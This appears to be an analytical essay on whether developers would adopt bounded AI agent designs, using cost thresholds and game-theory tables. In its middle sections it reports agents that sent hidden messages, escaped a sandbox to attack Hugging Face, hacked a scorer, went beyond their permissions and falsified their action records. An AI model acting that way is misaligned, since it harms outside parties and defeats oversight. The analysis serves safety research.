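Suppose an unrestricted agent would earn the lidar company \$10 million, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs \$50 million. The expected loss is \$500,000, so $L=0.05$, and a bounded agent has to deliver more than 95 percent of the value. If the chance of an accident is 6 percent, $L=0.3$ and the bounded agent only has to deliver more than 70 percent.

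In some cases $c$ may exceed 1. MONA's coding agent wrote better programs than the agent that cheated, which would be reason enough for a developer who noticed to choose it. For harder work, both $c$ and $L$ will probably change as AI improves. Byrnes expects $c$ to fall toward zero for very capable systems, but those systems could also do far more damage. By this calculation, bounded designs are the better choice only if $L$ rises fast enough to offset the fall in $c$.

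The developer may also bear only a share $s$ of the losses, while customers, suppliers and strangers bear the rest. It will then want

$$c>1-sL$$

| Share of losses the developer bears | Lowest acceptable $c$ if $L=0.05$ | Lowest acceptable $c$ if $L=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Half | 0.975 | 0.85 |
| One-fifth | 0.99 | 0.94 |

If $L$ is 0.3 and the developer bears a fifth of it, a bounded agent that does 85 percent of the work would be better for society, but the developer would turn it down.

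This assumes that the developer keeps all the value of the work. If it keeps only a share $v$ and its customers get the rest, the threshold becomes $1-(s/v)L$. A developer that keeps a fifth of the value and bears a fifth of the losses would make the same choice as society. So a developer is too reluctant to accept a bounded design only when its share of the losses is smaller than its share of the value. For ordinary accidents, either share could be larger. For very large ones, the developer's share of the losses is almost certainly smaller, because a company can't lose more than it has. A company worth \$100 million can pay at most a tenth of the damage from a \$1 billion accident.

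Competition can raise the threshold further. If most buyers want the single most capable agent, a product that is 95 percent as capable may earn far less than 95 percent of the leader's revenue.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest recent example of the losses in $L$ is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack began while the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. These included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

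OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents shared a store of software packages. Some discovered that they could leave one another messages in its folder names. They also used flaws in the store to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating on behalf of METR. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

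Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read about the test online and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had without breaking into another company's servers.

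This is the skill at getting past obstacles that Soares describes, applied to the scorer instead of the task. It is also reward hacking over many steps, which MONA is meant to prevent. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced the cheating, which the company says may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

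An overseer who rated each step would probably have stopped the attack early. One agent reasoned that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but continued because the attack might help with the goal. The overseer would not need to understand the whole plan to give that step a low rating.

However, OpenAI might have stopped the attack without changing how it trained the agents. The evaluation lacked protections that the company's products have. In later tests, ChatGPT's instructions and software made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced both figures itself, after it knew what to look for.

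A bounded design therefore has to compete with a monitored agent as well as an unprotected one. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company puts the cost of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computation it monitors. Suppose computation costs a fifth of what an agent's work is worth, so monitoring costs 0.04, and suppose it prevents three-quarters of the losses. With $L=0.3$, the monitored agent is worth

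$$1-0.04-0.25\times 0.3=0.885$$

With cheap monitoring that works, a bounded agent has to deliver more than 88.5 percent of the value instead of 70 percent, so such monitoring is one of the strongest commercial arguments against bounded designs. This argument weakens if more capable agents learn to fool the monitors. The agents in July were already looking for ways to edit the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they examined.

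### Pauses, a shelved model and the pressure to continue

The attack harmed OpenAI mainly by delaying its work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It described the "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure, so outsiders can't calculate $L$ from the episode. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and that the agents had also hacked four other services. OpenAI's account of its delays leaves out the costs to those services' owners.

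Part of the delay had a separate cause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow work on an upcoming model, Astra, because it might be dangerously good at hacking. Astra played no part in the attack. The large training run resumed on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

A second pause followed within weeks. On September 20, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

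OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after tests in which the model went beyond what users had authorized and misreported what it had done. The new model was better at persisting when tasks became difficult, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between greater persistence and keeping the model within its permissions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

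This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes turn down extra long-horizon ability because it comes with worse behavior. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the improvement from one version to the next. A developer that adopted a bounded design might have to give up much more ability, and would have to do so every year.

Leaders of the largest companies have also said they want to move more slowly. Rai notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined a call in September for a slower pace and stronger safety measures. Amodei had proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that outside evaluators be placed inside AI companies and that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, the news agency ANI reported that month. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman pledged that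 OpenAI would do the same. But a developer that wants the whole industry to slow down may still be unwilling to do so alone.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described Anthropic as insisting that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, while both it and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. By the end of that month, Anthropic too had paused some of its riskier training, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

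Revenue is growing so fast that even short delays are expensive. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed \$20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed \$40 billion. If revenue doubled every eight months and a pause delayed all of that growth by two weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 4 percent lower, since $2^{0.46/8}\approx 1.04$. A pause in training probably delays only part of the growth, so the loss should be smaller. But on the same assumption, a bounded design that put a company six months behind its rivals would cost it about 40 percent of its revenue.

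OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or restricted their agents but went on developing the same kind, and none of these decisions was a choice between an unrestricted agent and an approval-directed one or an oracle. The record shows that developers will give up something for safety, especially after an embarrassing accident, but not how low a $c$ they would accept.

### What developers say about approving steps

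No leading developer appears to have announced that it trains its main agents on step approval alone, or that it has tried this and rejected it. MONA's developers advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025. DeepSeek explained why it did not use models that score reasoning steps, but it was discussing them as a way to improve reasoning, not to keep agents safe.

OpenAI's account of the July attack comes closest to an endorsement. The company says it is making wider use of graders that assess "not only whether a task was completed, but how", and that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such graders would have been useful in July, when agents with impossible tasks got no reward for giving up.

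A grader of this kind can still leave the agent with a long training horizon. If it gives one score to the record of a whole attempt, that score can reinforce an early step that made a later one look better. The agents in July believed they faced such a grader, so they tried to fake an acceptable route to the flag. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for that kind of preparation, but OpenAI has not said it will use MONA to train its agents.

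Approval of individual actions is more common once a model is in use. OpenAI says that if its monitor pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or its coding product may have to review the action before Astra continues. For customers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. The company warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. It was willing to sell the product anyway, which suggests that customers will put up with some interruption. But the reviewer can only veto actions, and the agent still chooses its own plan. OpenAI's goal is for future models to behave so well that they never trigger the monitor.

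### What could change the balance

Stricter liability would raise the developer's share of the losses. With $L=0.3$, raising that share from one-fifth to four-fifths lowers the smallest acceptable $c$ from 0.94 to 0.76. The law would have to make developers pay for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, and would need a way to cover damage larger than a company's assets, such as compulsory insurance. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its safety practices match new requirements in California and the European Union. Such requirements may prevent some accidents, but they don't by themselves make the developer pay for the rest. Even a developer that paid for all the harm it caused might choose monitoring over a bounded design if monitoring were cheaper.

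Outside audits would help developers and buyers estimate $L$. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious it was. A company that misses such warnings will think its agents are safer than they are. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious cases.

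An audit of this kind takes a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues used about \$400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, and the investigators say they were aware that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

Bounded designs might be easier to audit before anyone uses them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. For an agent trained with MONA, an auditor could inspect the training code and confirm that no reward passes from later steps to earlier ones. This would establish one part of the safety case, though it would not prove that the agent is short-sighted,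 for the reasons Byrnes and Ngo gave. If regulators or insurers required a safety case, a developer might accept a lower $c$ to get approval sooner.

Agreements between developers would deal with the fear of losing customers. Suppose two companies can each choose a bounded design with $c=0.9$ or an unrestricted one with $L=0.3$, and each bears half of its own losses. Suppose also that if only one company is unrestricted, it takes customers worth 0.2 from the other. Each company's payoff is then:

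| | Rival is bounded | Rival is unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Unrestricted | 1.05 | 0.85 |

Whatever its rival does, a company gains 0.15 by being unrestricted. Yet each would get 0.90 if both were bounded, compared with 0.85 if both were unrestricted. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it would explain why a company might call for a general slowdown while refusing to slow down alone. An agreement could solve the problem if each company could check that the other was keeping to it. Customers can't tell from a finished product how a developer trained it, so the companies would need inspectors with access to the training code. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised might be able to do this if the companies gave them that access.

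If an agreement covered training but not use, customers could still turn a bounded product into an unrestricted agent. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi expects people to remove human approval as soon as it stops improving the results.

Developers could also use bounded designs only where accidents would be most expensive. Suppose a company's riskiest tasks account for a tenth of the value of its agents' work and 0.08 of a total $L$ of 0.1, and that a bounded agent delivers 80 percent of the value of any task without causing incidents:

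| Where the company uses bounded agents | Value after losses |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.90 |
| Everywhere | 0.80 |
| Only for the riskiest tenth | 0.96 |

This makes selective use much easier to justify than a complete switch. The lidar company might let an unrestricted agent tidy its test software but require an approval-directed one for signing contracts or changing the factory's controls. OpenAI already does something similar by limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

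Selective use depends on knowing which tasks are dangerous and keeping unrestricted agents within the safe ones. The attack on Hugging Face began in ExploitGym, an internal test that OpenAI believed it had cut off from the internet. An unrestricted agent can turn a harmless assignment into a dangerous one, so a company that relies on selective use would also have to pay for strong barriers around the work it considers safe.
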